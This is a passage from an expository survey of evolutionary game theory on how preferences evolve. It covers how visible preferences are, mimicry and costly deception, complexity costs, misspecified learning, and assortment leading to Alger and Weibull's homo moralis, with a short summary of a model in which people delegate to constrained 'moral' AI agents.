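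The clarity of the signal matters as well as how often it arrives. In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's example, a player sees either the opponent's true preferences or nothing. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, however often the signal arrives. Errors about residents do mutants a lot of harm because nearly everyone they meet is a resident. Suppose that mutants in the game above always recognise each other but mistake 5% of residents for mutants. When mutants are 1% of the population, their average payoff is 1.94, while residents average 2.00. Mutants do better than residents only if they start at more than about 2.5% of the population.

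### The Prisoner's Dilemma at p below 1

Partial visibility can thus help a population leave a bad convention, but it does not help a population keep cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Heller and Mohlin report that in games of this kind mutual cooperation is unstable whenever p, the chance of seeing a partner's preferences, is below 1.

Cooperation breaks down because the one type that survived under full visibility cooperates only with a partner who is certain to cooperate. When players sometimes fail to see a partner's preferences, they have to judge that partner by the population as a whole, and if it contains even a few defectors, an unknown partner is never certain to cooperate. Residents therefore stop giving to unknown partners. They can't rely on each other even when they recognise their own type, because the partner may not have recognised them.

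Residents who tolerate a little doubt avoid the collapse, but more demanding mutants can still exploit them, as they can when preferences are fully visible.

Defection is not stable at these values of p either. Indifferent mutants can defect against everyone except partners they recognise as mutants. When two of them meet, each receives 3 with probability p and gives up 1 with probability p, so they average 2p while residents get 0. Heller and Mohlin therefore find that the Prisoner's Dilemma has no stable state for p strictly between 0 and 1. The table shows which conventions are stable when preferences depend only on what the two players do.

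| Game | p = 0 | p between 0 and 1 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | Defection | None | Cooperation |
| Conventions worth 2 and 1 | Both | Both up to p = 2/3, then only the better | Only the better |
| Conventions worth 6 and 2 | Both | Only the better | Only the better |

Cooperation can survive when preferences are seen less often if players' preferences also depend on who the partner is. Consider residents who want to cooperate with their own type and defect against everyone else. When they can't see a partner's type, they assume it is their own, since nearly everyone's is, and cooperate. If residents see a partner's type with probability p, a defector gets 0 when they see his type and 3 when they don't, an average of 3(1 − p). This is less than the residents' 2 if p is above 1/3. In the repeated game, permanent retaliators needed the chance of another round to pass the same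 threshold, because a defector there gets 3 once and then 0, instead of 2 in every round.

But preferences of this kind weaken the case for efficiency. Herold and Kuzmics proved that when preferences can depend on the partner's type, and players see them perfectly or almost perfectly, any symmetric outcome can be stable if it gives residents more than the lowest payoff others could force on them. In the running example, residents might never give to other types and toss a coin to decide whether to give to each other. They would average 1, half of what they could get, and mutants with a secret handshake would not displace them, because residents give nothing to any mutant they recognise.

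### Mimics

So far p has been fixed, but selection also acts on how visible preferences are. Samuelson objects in his slides that if residents' preferences win them good treatment, the most successful newcomer is a hybrid who appears to have those preferences but is self-interested. Once signs of preferences can evolve separately from the preferences themselves, he writes, "all bets are off". Three years earlier, in a passage that Gamba quotes, he had argued that the indirect evolutionary approach could meet this challenge only if the model itself determined how visible preferences are.

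Robson and Samuelson restated the objection in 2011, in a passage that Heller and Mohlin quote. People may read feelings from a tightening of the lips or a flash of the eyes, but these signs and their connection with feelings also evolved. Animals mimic one another, and humans mislead each other about their intentions. A complete theory would therefore have to cover how preferences, signs and reactions to signs evolve together.

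The earlier point that people can fake a raised eyebrow but not a preference holds only if players see the preference itself. If they see a face or a reputation instead, a mimic can copy it.

While mimics are rare, selection for better disguise is also much stronger than selection for better detection. Suppose residents in the running example cooperate with anyone who passes for one of them, mimics make up 1% of the population, and residents catch half of them. A mimic who is caught 40% of the time instead of 50% gains 0.3 per meeting. A resident who catches 60% of mimics instead of 50% gains 0.1 per meeting with a mimic, which averages 0.001 over all meetings. The mimic's gain is about 300 times larger, and the gap narrows as mimics become more common.

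### Deception as a skill with a price

Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. In their model, a type consists of a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication, which is a whole number from 1 upwards. Level 1 does not reduce fitness, and each higher level reduces it more than the one below. This loss can be read biologically as the large amount of energy that brain tissue uses, or culturally as the time a person spends learning to manipulate others instead of learning something else.

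When two players of different levels meet, the cleverer one deceives the other with some probability. The deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then chooses the best reply to this false belief. The only limit on deception is that victims never choose an action that, given their own preferences, is not a best reply to any possible belief. When deception fails, or when the two players have the same level, both see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium in terms of their utilities.

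In this model, an outcome is efficient if it maximises the sum of the two players' fitness payoffs, not counting the fitness they give up for cognition. Heller and Mohlin's main theorem is that in almost every game a stable population plays efficiently in every match, even if the ability to deceive lowers fitness only slightly and deception always works.

The secret handshake explains why. Suppose that two of the cleverest residents, whom no other resident can deceive, play inefficiently when they meet. Equally clever mutants with the same cognitive cost can enter, treat all residents as the cleverest residents do, including by tricking them, and play efficiently with each other. They earn at least as much as the cleverest residents against everyone and more among themselves. Less clever residents are vulnerable in a similar way to mutants of their own level. Cleverer players may trick those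 mutants, but no more profitably than they already trick the type that the mutants copy.

The remaining case, a mixture of types that play efficiently among themselves but inefficiently with each other, would not last. In the running game, suppose half of the population are deceivers, who cooperate with each other and always trick the other half into giving, and that their skill lowers their payoff by 2. Deceivers average 2 from their own kind and 3 from the others, less 2 for their skill, which leaves 0.5. The naive half get −1 from deceivers and 2 from each other, which also averages 0.5. This balance is unstable. If deceivers rise to 51%, they average 0.49 and the naive 0.47, so deceivers keep spreading. If they fall to 49%, they average 0.51 and the naive 0.53, so deceivers keep declining. Before the deduction for skill, a pair of the same type produces a total of 4 and a mixed pair only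 2, so whichever type becomes slightly more common has the advantage.

### How much a lie must cost

Efficiency is necessary for stability in this model but not sufficient. When everyone cooperates, a deceiver can defect while making its victim expect cooperation. Let g be the most that a player can gain by deviating alone from the efficient outcome. A mutant of a higher level n has a cognitive cost k and deceives level 1 residents with probability q. It gets the efficient payoff plus qg, less k, so it does better than residents if g is greater than k/q. Heller and Mohlin call the smallest value of k/q over all higher levels the effective cost of deception. An efficient outcome in which everyone takes the same action is stable exactly when g is no greater than this cost.

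This result applies to generic games in which some action keeps a partner's payoff below the efficient payoff. A game is generic if no two outcomes give a player the same payoff or give the pair the same total. The running example meets these conditions, with defection as the punishing action, and its g is 1. The two environments in the table are invented, and in each, only one higher level is worth having.

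| | Costly deception | Cheap deception |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness cost of the skill | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Chance of deceiving a resident | 50% | 50% |
| Effective cost of deception | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Deceiver's average among cooperators | 1.75 | 2.2 |
| Cooperators' average | 2 | 2 |

Cooperation is stable in the first environment. In the second, deceivers invade, and the population never settles because no other outcome is stable either. Heller and Mohlin conjecture, without a formal analysis, that it cycles between phases in which almost everyone is naive and cooperates and phases in which people of different cognitive levels coexist and play inefficiently.

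Where cooperation is stable, everybody has the lowest level of skill in deception, because that skill brings no advantage when all players do the same thing anyway. Nobody lies in equilibrium, so the loss that lying would bring matters only as a deterrent. Heller and Mohlin prove stability with residents who cooperate only when certain of cooperation in return. The earlier objection that such residents rely on a weakly dominated action therefore applies here too.

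Outside generic games, deception can persist and be very wasteful. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, suppose that players with a second level of cognition always deceive those with only the first, but that the extra level lowers their payoff by 1. A population can then be stable with 1% naive players and 99% deceivers. Naive players lose almost every game, while deceivers mostly meet each other and draw, but still lose 1 for their extra cognition. Both types average −0.99, almost as bad as losing every game. Since one player's win is always the other's loss, every outcome still counts as efficient by the definition above, which ignores the payoff lost to cognition.

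### Do equals see through each other?

Heller and Mohlin's cooperators are safe because the model assumes that two players of equal cognitive level see each other's preferences perfectly. This makes the handshake among the cleverest players possible, and it means a would-be exploiter must give up some fitness to reach a higher level and cannot rely on being hard to read. But two accomplished liars may well find each other as hard to read as honest people find them. The assumption follows from treating the ability to deceive and the ability to detect deception as a single skill, and Heller and Mohlin grant that the two are probably not identical. Samuelson's mimic, for example, would be good at looking trustworthy but need not be good at reading others.

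They tested the assumption by letting equally clever players see each other's preferences only with probability p. For any p above zero, the cleverest residents must still play efficiently with each other, in a slightly weaker sense. But cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is unstable for every p below 1, however large the penalty for deception, because a mutant can exploit residents' uncertainty without deceiving anybody. Cooperation in the first column of the table above would therefore break down at p = 0.99, although deception there loses more than it gains.

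Some of the model's other assumptions make cooperation harder, so they are less worrying. For example, victims of deception believe any story and never learn that people who tell such stories often defect. Heller and Mohlin expect the stable outcomes to remain stable if deception is weaker.

They also consider preferences that depend on the partner's type. Cooperation within a group can then be stable, as can many inefficient outcomes, if deceiving the group's members loses more fitness than it gains. If the fitness lost by deceiving is small enough, any stable outcome in which everyone acts alike must be a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game, as when preferences are hidden.

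### A visible commitment in place of a visible preference

People whose preferences are hidden might still be able to commit visibly to cooperating. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study this in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma where people send AI agents to act for them. Each person chooses between an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect, and a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate. Partners meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences, but in the main model they always see which AI the other has chosen.

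This avoids the mimicry objection, since a selfish person who adopts the moral AI to look trustworthy can no longer defect. Its weakness is that selfish people can see the commitment too.

Applied to the running example, the model has a population of selfish people and of conditional cooperators who value mutual cooperation at 4. Without AI, the conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. When moral AI is available, some of them adopt it once they exceed a fifth of the population. If they make up 40%, then in equilibrium 62.5% of them, a quarter of the whole population, use it. The other conditional cooperators cooperate with these users and defect against everyone else. Selfish people never adopt the moral AI and always defect.

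Everyone would have received 0 without the technology. Users of the moral AI now average 0.2, conditional cooperators with an unconstrained AI 0.5, and selfish people 0.75. Users of the moral AI accept their low fitness because they enjoy mutual cooperation enough to find the two AIs equally attractive. Selection depends only on fitness, so the selfish type spreads. Ao and Wu call the moral AI "self-liquidating" because fewer conditional cooperators find the commitment worthwhile as they become scarcer, and the last users give it up when conditional cooperators are a fifth of the population. Everyone then defects and gets 0, as they would have without AI, but the share of conditional cooperators has halved.

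If people see a partner's AI only half of the time, adoption in this example ends when conditional cooperators fall to 40%, instead of 20%. Lower visibility makes the commitment less useful, so it reduces the share of conditional cooperators by less. If the restriction instead fails 10% of the time and leaves the user free to defect, adoption continues until conditional cooperators fall to about 19%, because users keep most of the commitment's benefit and occasionally avoid the sacrifice it requires.

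The assumption of full visibility is not yet met in practice. Ao and Wu mention a protocol under which AI agents publish a description of their identity, provider and capabilities, but the protocol doesn't certify what an agent is unable to do.

People do better if they can refuse to interact. In one equilibrium, both types then use the moral AI and turn away anyone who does not. Selfish people adopt it because otherwise nobody would deal with them. Both types get a payoff of 2, so selection between them stops. Other equilibria still favour the selfish type, and the model does not determine which equilibrium a population will reach.

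The result also depends on people having only two AIs to choose from. The moral AI makes its user's cooperation credible but also gives to defectors, while the unconstrained AI lets its user defect against them but commits the user to nothing. Ao and Wu cite 2004 work by Moshe Tennenholtz in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. Such programs can sustain cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and a person using one could be credible to cooperators without giving to defectors.

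## Whether preferences survive competition from fixed actions

A visible preference benefits its holder only if partners adjust to it. In the models of visible preferences, partners always adjust, because everyone plays an equilibrium given the players' preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues drop this assumption and let two kinds of player compete. Optimisers put a visible weight α on their partner's payoff and choose their best action against each partner. Fixed players take the same action against everyone, and their partners know that action beforehand.

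The efficiency theorem allows every preference, including a preference for one action whatever the partner does. Someone with that preference behaves just like a fixed player, so the theorem already covers competition from fixed players. The models in which altruism or spite was stable allowed only preferences that put some weight on the partner's payoff, and with almost any weight a player still responds to what the partner does. Adding fixed players to those models would therefore introduce a new kind of competitor.

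### Refusing to respond

In the effort game with k = −0.5, self-interested optimisers choose 0.4 each and get 0.16. A spiteful mutant with a weight of −0.2 does better, because its partner anticipates its extra effort and cuts back.

Now suppose the residents are fixed players who always choose 0.4. The mutant then prefers an effort of 0.42 and gets 0.1596, less than the residents get from each other, so spite no longer spreads. Playing a fixed effort hardly helps an individual who meets the mutant, since a fixed player gets 0.156, about the same as an optimiser. It protects the population because the mutant no longer gains from its spite.

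Players who always choose 2/3 also keep out altruists. With k = 0.5, an altruist who puts a weight of 1/3 on the other player's payoff spreads among self-interested optimisers because they respond to the altruist with more effort. Fixed players don't respond, so an altruist gets 0.441 against them, while they get 0.444 against each other. Altruists get 0.469 against each other, but they do better overall only if they already make up about 35% of the population.

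### Every stable type has a double

DiGiovanni and colleagues' first proposition describes what survives when optimisers compete with fixed players and neither loses fitness because of how it decides. It uses neutral stability, a weaker test than Maynard Smith and Price's. A strategy is neutrally stable if no rare mutant can do better than the residents, though some may do equally well.

The proposition covers symmetric two-player games that meet three conditions. Each pair of weights leads to exactly one equilibrium, each action has exactly one best reply for a player with a given weight, and some weight can lead a player to any given action. Two kinds of strategy are then neutrally stable:

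- the fixed action that two self-interested players would choose in equilibrium; and
- any weight that is neutrally stable against all other weights, such as α = k/(2 − k) in the effort game.

No strategy is evolutionarily stable in the full sense.

Fixed mutants can't do better than residents with a stable weight, because some weight would lead an optimiser to take the same action as the mutant, and no rival weight does better than the residents' own. But for each stable type, there is a fixed player who behaves in the same way. Fixed players who choose 2/3 get 0.444 from each other, and so do self-interested optimisers. Altruists with a weight of 1/3 choose 0.75 and get 0.469, and a fixed player who always chooses 0.75 gets the same among them.

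Players who always choose 0.75, as the altruists do with one another, can become common by chance. They then make it possible for self-interested players to invade, just as unconditional cooperators let defectors invade a tit-for-tat population. A self-interested optimiser gets 0.465 against an altruist, who adjusts, and 0.473 against a fixed player, who does not. Once fixed players are about half of the population, self-interested players do better than the altruists' 0.469 and can spread.

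### A small cost of optimising

DiGiovanni and colleagues break the tie between the two types by subtracting a small amount from the optimiser's fitness, because an optimiser has to work out a reply to every partner and a fixed player does not. Their second proposition is that with any such deduction, however small, the only stable strategy in a single game is the fixed action that self-interested players would choose, and that this action becomes evolutionarily stable.

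The proof has two steps. First, optimisers of any kind lose to a fixed player who always takes the action they take with each other, since that player gets the same payoff without the fitness loss from optimising. Second, among fixed players, only those who play the self-interested equilibrium resist invasion, because any other fixed action can be beaten by a different one.

With k = 0.5 and a cost of 0.00001, players fixed at an effort of 0.75 earn 0.00001 more than the altruists and slowly replace them. Fixed players who choose slightly less effort then do better still, and effort falls until everyone chooses 2/3. Everyone's payoff ends up 0.024 lower, a loss about 2,400 times the saving that let the fixed players spread.

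In the running example, a self-interested optimiser loses fitness by doing a calculation that always leads it to defect, so players who defect without calculating take over. Therefore, in a single game, selection on preferences gives the same result as selection on strategies if optimising lowers fitness.

### One preference for many games

People play many different games, and fixed players need to learn an action for each one. DiGiovanni and colleagues model this by penalising players for each parameter they use. A fixed player incurs the penalty for every distinct action it uses. An optimiser incurs it once, for its weight, plus a small penalty for optimising, however many games it plays.

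Suppose that half of all meetings are effort games with k = 0.5 and half have k = −0.5, and that an optimiser must use one weight for both games. The weight that no other weight can beat is about 0.15, which is altruistic. It is positive because players put more effort into the game with k = 0.5, where efforts reinforce each other, so that game matters more to selection. A population of these altruists has an average payoff of 0.309 over the two games, compared with 0.302 for a self-interested population. The altruists also do slightly better in the game with k = −0.5, where holding back is good for both players.

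A mutant with a separate fixed action for each game can exploit the altruists. It plays 0.73 in one game and 0.44 in the other, and the altruists adjust to these actions. The table gives each type's average fitness against the altruists, before costs and with two values of the per-parameter cost. The cost of optimising is 0.00001.

| | Before costs | Per-parameter cost 0.001 | Per-parameter cost 0.002 |
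|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists with one weight | 0.3090 | 0.3080 | 0.3070 |
| Fixed player with two actions | 0.3104 | 0.3084 | 0.3064 |
| Fixed player with one action | 0.2921 | 0.2911 | 0.2901 |

The mutant with two actions does better than the altruists and can invade at the lower cost, but not at the higher one. The threshold is a cost of about 0.0014, which is how much the mutant gains by fitting its action to each game.

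### The simulations

DiGiovanni and colleagues simulate the case of two games and don't prove a general result. They start with ten players of random types. In each of 30 rounds, a player usually switches to the best reply, net of costs, to one randomly chosen member of the population. Occasionally a player switches to a random strategy instead, with a probability that starts at 1%, declines, and is zero from round 22 on. The cost of optimising is always 0.00001.

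In the first experiment, half of the games have a k of 0.001, so partners barely affect each other, and the other half have a stronger k that varies from −0.9 to 0.9. With a per-parameter cost of 0.001, optimisers nearly always take over. They are altruistic when the stronger k is positive and spiteful when it is negative, and their altruistic or spiteful weight grows with the size of k. They are roughly self-interested when it is within 0.1 of zero. When it is −0.01, the two games are so alike that a player with one fixed action wins.

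Strong interactions shape preferences even when they are uncommon. If one game has a k of −0.75 and the other 0.05, the population is spiteful even when only a small share of games are harmful. Increasing that share beyond about a tenth makes little further difference. This is because a weight changes a player's own effort in proportion to k, and a partner's effort changes the player's payoff in proportion to k, so selection on the weight grows roughly with the square of k.

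In mixes of games with k = 0.5 and k = −0.5, players end up at the self-interested equilibrium when there is no per-parameter cost, and total payoffs are near their lowest. At intermediate costs, the population swings between self-interested optimisers and fixed players who exploit them. At a cost of 0.0015, close to the threshold calculated above, optimisers with a stable weight take over in every mix. Payoffs are then at their highest if at most 70% of the games have the negative k. When 90% do, the optimisers are spiteful and payoffs are nearly at their lowest. A high cost of learning separate actions therefore favours having a preference, but whether that preference is kind depends on the games people play.

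The differences in payoffs are small. In the even mix, altruists gain about 2% over a self-interested population, and DiGiovanni and colleagues rescale their welfare figures to make the pattern visible.

### Are the costs realistic?

In these simulations, the penalty for each extra parameter is 100 to 200 times the penalty for being able to optimise. DiGiovanni and colleagues chose the per-parameter penalty in the experiments on altruism and spite by looking for roughly the lowest value at which optimisers almost always won. The simulations therefore show which penalties favour preferences, but provide no evidence that real penalties are that high.

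They concede that the ratio may look unrealistic. They defend it by arguing that learning to optimise is a fixed start-up cost, which can be tiny, while a player has to learn each separate habit and recognise when to use it. This fits poorly with their original reason for imposing a cost on optimisers, which was that an optimiser has to compute a reply to each opponent. That cost recurs at every meeting. An optimiser also has to recognise which game it is in and know what its partner wants, and the model includes no cost for either.

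The model also limits fixed players to a list of separate actions. A player could instead follow a simple formula that sets effort from k and ignores the partner. If that formula counted as one parameter, the player could gain the full advantage of 0.0014 with no greater penalty than an optimiser.

A further assumption is that players can see each other's preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues justify this with results showing that, under certain conditions, players who meet repeatedly learn each other's utility functions, but acknowledge that players often have reason to mislead. People who meet often enough to learn each other's preferences can usually also reward and punish each other, so the justification fits repeated games better than one-shot games.

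### What a secret handshake costs

Complexity costs also affect the efficiency theorem, whose proof relies on a mutant that treats residents as they treat each other and plays efficiently with its own kind. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this mutant is more complex than a fixed player or an ordinary optimiser because it has to select a different equilibrium for each kind of opponent. When they give it a higher complexity cost, the fixed self-interested action remains evolutionarily stable.

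The reason is that rare mutants seldom meet each other. In the effort game with k = 0.5, two handshakers who meet each get 0.5 instead of 0.444, a gain of 0.056. But they incur the extra cost in every meeting. If the cost is 0.001, they gain overall only once they exceed 1.8% of the population. If it is 0.00002, about 0.04% is enough.

The handshake fails because the definition of stability lets mutants be as rare as one likes while the cost stays the same. If the cost shrinks towards zero while the mutants' share stays at, say, 1%, the handshake succeeds. Swinkels and Samuelson's *Evolutionary Stability with Lexicographic Preferences* traces the difference between two definitions of stability to which of these quantities goes to zero first. The order also matters in repeated games, where Binmore and Samuelson's finding that stable play is efficient assumes that mutants matter more than complexity.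 Volij's *In Defense of DEFECT or Cooperation does not Justify the Solution Concept* (1998) gives complexity priority and finds that only permanent defection is stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether a handshake works in a real population depends on its cost relative to how many mutants appear at once, and the theory doesn't determine either.

A preference for the simpler of two equally good strategies can also favour efficient play. *Communication, complexity, and evolutionary stability* (Wärneryd, 1998) studies players who have this preference and who exchange messages that do not affect payoffs before the game. In a class of games where players' interests coincide, only the best outcome is then stable.

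*Language, Meaning, and Games* (Heller, 2014), a comment on a related model, suggests why. It considers three conventions with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. Residents send every message equally often, then play the worst convention if their messages match and the middle one if they don't. With four messages, their average payoff is 1.75. Mutants can't recognise each other by an unused message, because residents use them all. But if one message is slightly harder to pronounce, and players avoid it whenever the payoffs are otherwise equal, the residents' defence fails because it requires them to use every message.

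Heller objects that this works only if players treat the tiny cost purely as a tie-breaker. He shows that if players weigh a small cost of lying against their payoffs, residents send the costlier messages a little less often and the poor convention survives. DiGiovanni and colleagues subtract their cost from fitness like any other loss, so this objection doesn't apply to them. Their residents also have no defence to maintain, so complexity lowers only the mutants' fitness.

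For several games, they conjecture without proof that a large enough cost on handshakers would leave their simulation results unchanged. Under the usual definition this is plausible, again because mutants can be arbitrarily rare. But a handshake needn't be very complex. In the even mix of games above, a mutant could use one extra parameter, however many games there are, to put a weight of 0.15 on residents' payoffs and 1 on its own kind's. Two such mutants would average 0.333 with each other instead of 0.309. At a per-parameter cost of 0.0015, they would spread once they exceeded about 6% of the population.

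### Rules and beliefs that serve several games

A simple rule can have strategic advantages even when simplicity saves nothing. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2015) lets players choose whether to treat different games alike, and assumes that partners can see this choice. In its example, players are equally likely to face a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 9, mutual defection pays each player 1, and a lone defector gets 9.5 while the cooperator gets 0. The Stag Hunt has the same payoffs, except that a lone defector gets 8.5.

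Players who tell the two games apart defect in the first and get 1, so they average at most 5 even if they cooperate in the second. Players who treat the two as one game can cooperate in both and get 9. They have no reason to switch to defecting, because defecting against a cooperator would also give them 9 on average. If a player began to distinguish the games, the partner would notice and defect in both. If partners couldn't see whether a player distinguishes the games, players would go back to treating each game separately.

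In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, He and Libgober (2020) study players who care only about their own payoffs. Some inherit a mistaken model of the game, which they fit to their experience as well as they can. Evolutionary success depends on actual payoffs, and players can see which group a partner belongs to.

One example is a market with two sellers. If both understand the market, each offers 1/3 and earns 0.111. If one believes that extra sales lower the price only half as much as they really do, that seller offers 1/2, the rival cuts back to 1/4, and the mistaken seller earns 0.125. No commitment to a fixed quantity would earn more against a rival who understands the market. The same mistake gives the best commitment in a market of any size, because sellers estimate the size from the prices they see, whereas a fixed quantity would suit only one size.

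This weakens the case for altruism as the simplest rule for many games. A mistaken optimiser also needs only one inherited parameter, yet it gains from commitment much as a fixed player with a separate action for each game does. One mistake won't fit every collection of games, though, and He and Libgober show when a player needs more flexibility. In another of their examples, two situations are equally likely and players have three actions. The table gives the payoffs that different newcomers can get against residents who understand the game. A newcomer with a fixed belief has the same best reply to the third action in both situations. The rows for fixed beliefs give upper limits on the payoffs.

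| Type | First situation | Second situation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, with each other | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Fixed belief, replies with the first action | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Fixed belief, replies with the second action | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Fixed belief, replies with the third action | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Mistaken learner | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The mistaken learner does better than the residents, which no fixed belief does. The learner wrongly thinks that the outcome depends only on its own action, and it has two versions of this belief, one for each situation. It learns from experience which version fits, and each version leads it to the best commitment for that situation. He and Libgober's theorem generalises the example. If experience is enough to distinguish the situations, some mistaken learner can invade a population of accurate players unless those players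 already get as much as they could by committing first in every situation. He and Libgober do not penalise complexity. With DiGiovanni and colleagues' complexity penalty, a learner with a separate belief for each situation might lose as much as a fixed player with a separate action for each.

Learning can also turn mistaken players into conditional cooperators. In He and Libgober's investment game, two players each invest one or two units, and the return on each unit rises with the total. With suitable numbers, each player gets 2 if both invest one unit and 2.5 if both invest two. If they invest different amounts, the lower investor gets 3 and the higher investor 0.5, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The mistaken players believe that something lowers returns by a fixed amount. To explain the returns they see, they conclude that each unit invested adds more than it does, and they overestimate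 most when total investment is low.

When mistaken players are rare, they mostly meet accurate players, who invest one unit. The low totals make the mistaken players so optimistic that they invest two units with everybody, and they average about 0.5 while accurate players get 2. When mistaken players are common, they mostly see high totals, and their estimate becomes more moderate. They then invest two units with each other and one with accurate players. They get 2.5, while a rare accurate player gets 2.

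Either type can therefore keep out the other once it is common, as with two competing conventions. This reversal can't happen with fixed preferences, because how such players treat each type of partner doesn't depend on how common the types are. It also requires players to know which group a partner belongs to. When nobody can tell, players who misunderstand the game can't do better than players who understand it.

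## Meeting one's own type: cooperation without visible preferences

In the running example, everyone defects when preferences are hidden, but only if partners also meet at random. Relatives, neighbours and former classmates meet each other more often than they would by chance, and they often get their values from the same source. So rare mutants may meet each other quite often, even though nobody can tell who is a mutant.

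### How often mutants meet each other

Alger and Weibull's *Homo Moralis* (2013) measures this tendency with an index of assortment, σ. It is a resident's chance of meeting a resident minus a mutant's chance of meeting a resident, when mutants are very rare. Residents then almost always meet other residents, so σ is in effect the chance that a mutant's partner is another mutant. Under random matching, σ = 0.

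For siblings, σ is 1/2 if each child takes its values from one parent, chosen at random. A child with a rare mutation almost always has one mutant parent and one resident parent, so a brother or sister has the same mutation half the time. This holds whether values pass through genes or upbringing.

Assortment can also occur among unrelated people. In another of Alger and Weibull's examples, graduates set up businesses in pairs, and half of them choose a partner from their own class of 100. A teacher changes the views on business ethics of 40 students in one class. Each convert partners with a classmate half of the time, and 39 of the 99 classmates are also converts, so σ is 0.5 × 39/99, or about 0.2.

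Assortment matters even when individuals inherit fixed strategies. In the running example, giving always lowers the giver's payoff by 1. But if the probability of meeting a cooperator is higher by σ for cooperators than for defectors, cooperators receive more gifts. Their average payoff minus that of defectors is therefore 3σ − 1. Among siblings, σ = 0.5, so cooperators are 0.5 ahead and take over. With σ = 0.2, they are 0.4 behind and die out.

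The threshold σ = 1/3 is an instance of a rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2023) gives the rule as rb > c, where r is the relatedness of giver and recipient, b the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the giver. Altruism evolves if this condition holds. Here b is 3 and c is 1, so r must exceed 1/3. The chance of another round and the chance of seeing a partner's type had the same threshold. In all three cases, giving is worthwhile only if it raises the giver's chance of receiving 3 by at least 1/3.

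Users of a secret handshake seldom meet each other when they are rare. But a mutant who interacts with a sibling meets another mutant half of the time, however rare the mutation is, and the two don't need to recognise each other.

### What if the other player did the same?

Alger and Weibull ask which preferences selection would favour under these conditions. Their answer is a type they call *homo moralis*. If w(x, y) is again the fitness of someone who plays x against y, this type's utility is

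u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · w(x, y) + κ · w(x, x).

The first part is the player's own fitness, given what the partner does. The second is the fitness the player would have if the partner did the same. The weight on the second part, κ, is between 0 and 1 and measures the degree of morality. A player with κ = 0 is self-interested, while a player with κ = 1 does what would be best if everybody did it. Alger and Weibull compare the latter to Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could want everyone to follow.

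In the running example, cooperating lowers a player's own fitness by 1 whatever the partner does, but when both players cooperate, each gets 2 more than when both defect. Cooperating therefore changes a moralist's utility by −(1 − κ) + 2κ, or 3κ − 1, so a moralist cooperates if κ is above 1/3. This is the same expression as the cooperators' lead over defectors, with κ in place of σ.

### Why the stable degree of morality equals σ

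The match holds in general. Suppose all residents play x, and a few mutants play y. A mutant meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another mutant with probability σ, so its average fitness is

(1 − σ) · w(y, x) + σ · w(y, y).

This is the utility that a moralist with κ = σ gets from playing y against x. If the residents are such moralists, they already play the strategy that maximizes it. Any mutant who acts differently gets less, provided that the residents' best choice is unique. Alger and Weibull therefore write that the residents preempt mutants.

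Conversely, if the residents play a strategy that a moralist with κ = σ would not choose, some other strategy gives rare mutants a higher average fitness, and a mutant who always plays that strategy can invade. Self-interest is therefore unstable whenever σ is positive and self-interested residents behave differently from moralists with κ = σ.

For example, in the effort game with k = 0.5, m = 1 and σ = 1/4, self-interested residents choose an effort of 0.667 and get 0.444. Mutants who choose 0.727 average 0.446, because a quarter of their partners make the same extra effort, so they spread. If the residents are instead moralists with κ = 1/4, they all choose 0.727 and get 0.463. Among them, a mutant who chooses 0.667 averages 0.460 and one who chooses the efficient effort of 1 averages 0.398, so neither spreads.

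Assortment therefore favours more cooperative behaviour but guarantees an efficient outcome only if σ is 1. The table gives the average fitness of a stable population in four games. One is a Prisoner's Dilemma from Alger and Weibull's paper in which each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2.

| Game | σ = 0 | σ = 1/4 | σ = 1/2 | Best possible |
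|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with 7, 5, 3 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 4.56 | 5 |
| Effort game, k = 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.463 | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| Hawk-Dove | 0.67 | 1.52 | 1.85 | 2 |

In the running example, the population switches from no cooperation to full cooperation as σ passes 1/3. In the other Prisoner's Dilemma, the change is gradual. Everyone defects up to σ = 1/4, cooperates part of the time between 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperates from σ = 2/3. Two siblings, for example, would each cooperate with probability 2/3.

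### Moralists, altruists and people who want efficiency

In the running example, altruists and moralists make the same choices, since both cooperate if their weight, α or κ, is above 1/3. In the effort game, a population of altruists with α = 1/4 would choose 0.727, as moralists with κ = 1/4 do. Altruists and moralists choose differently in games where the best action depends on coordinating with the partner.

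In a coordination game with conventions worth 2 and 1, altruists and efficiency-seekers stay with the worse convention if everyone else plays it, since a mismatch gives both players nothing. A moralist gets a utility of 1 from staying and 2κ from switching, and so switches if κ is above 1/2, even though neither player gets anything when the partner is a resident. Selection favours switching if σ is also above 1/2. With σ = 0.6, switchers meet each other in 60% of their meetings and get 2 each time, an average of 1.2, while residents get 1. Enough assortment thus lets a population leave a bad convention without any signal.

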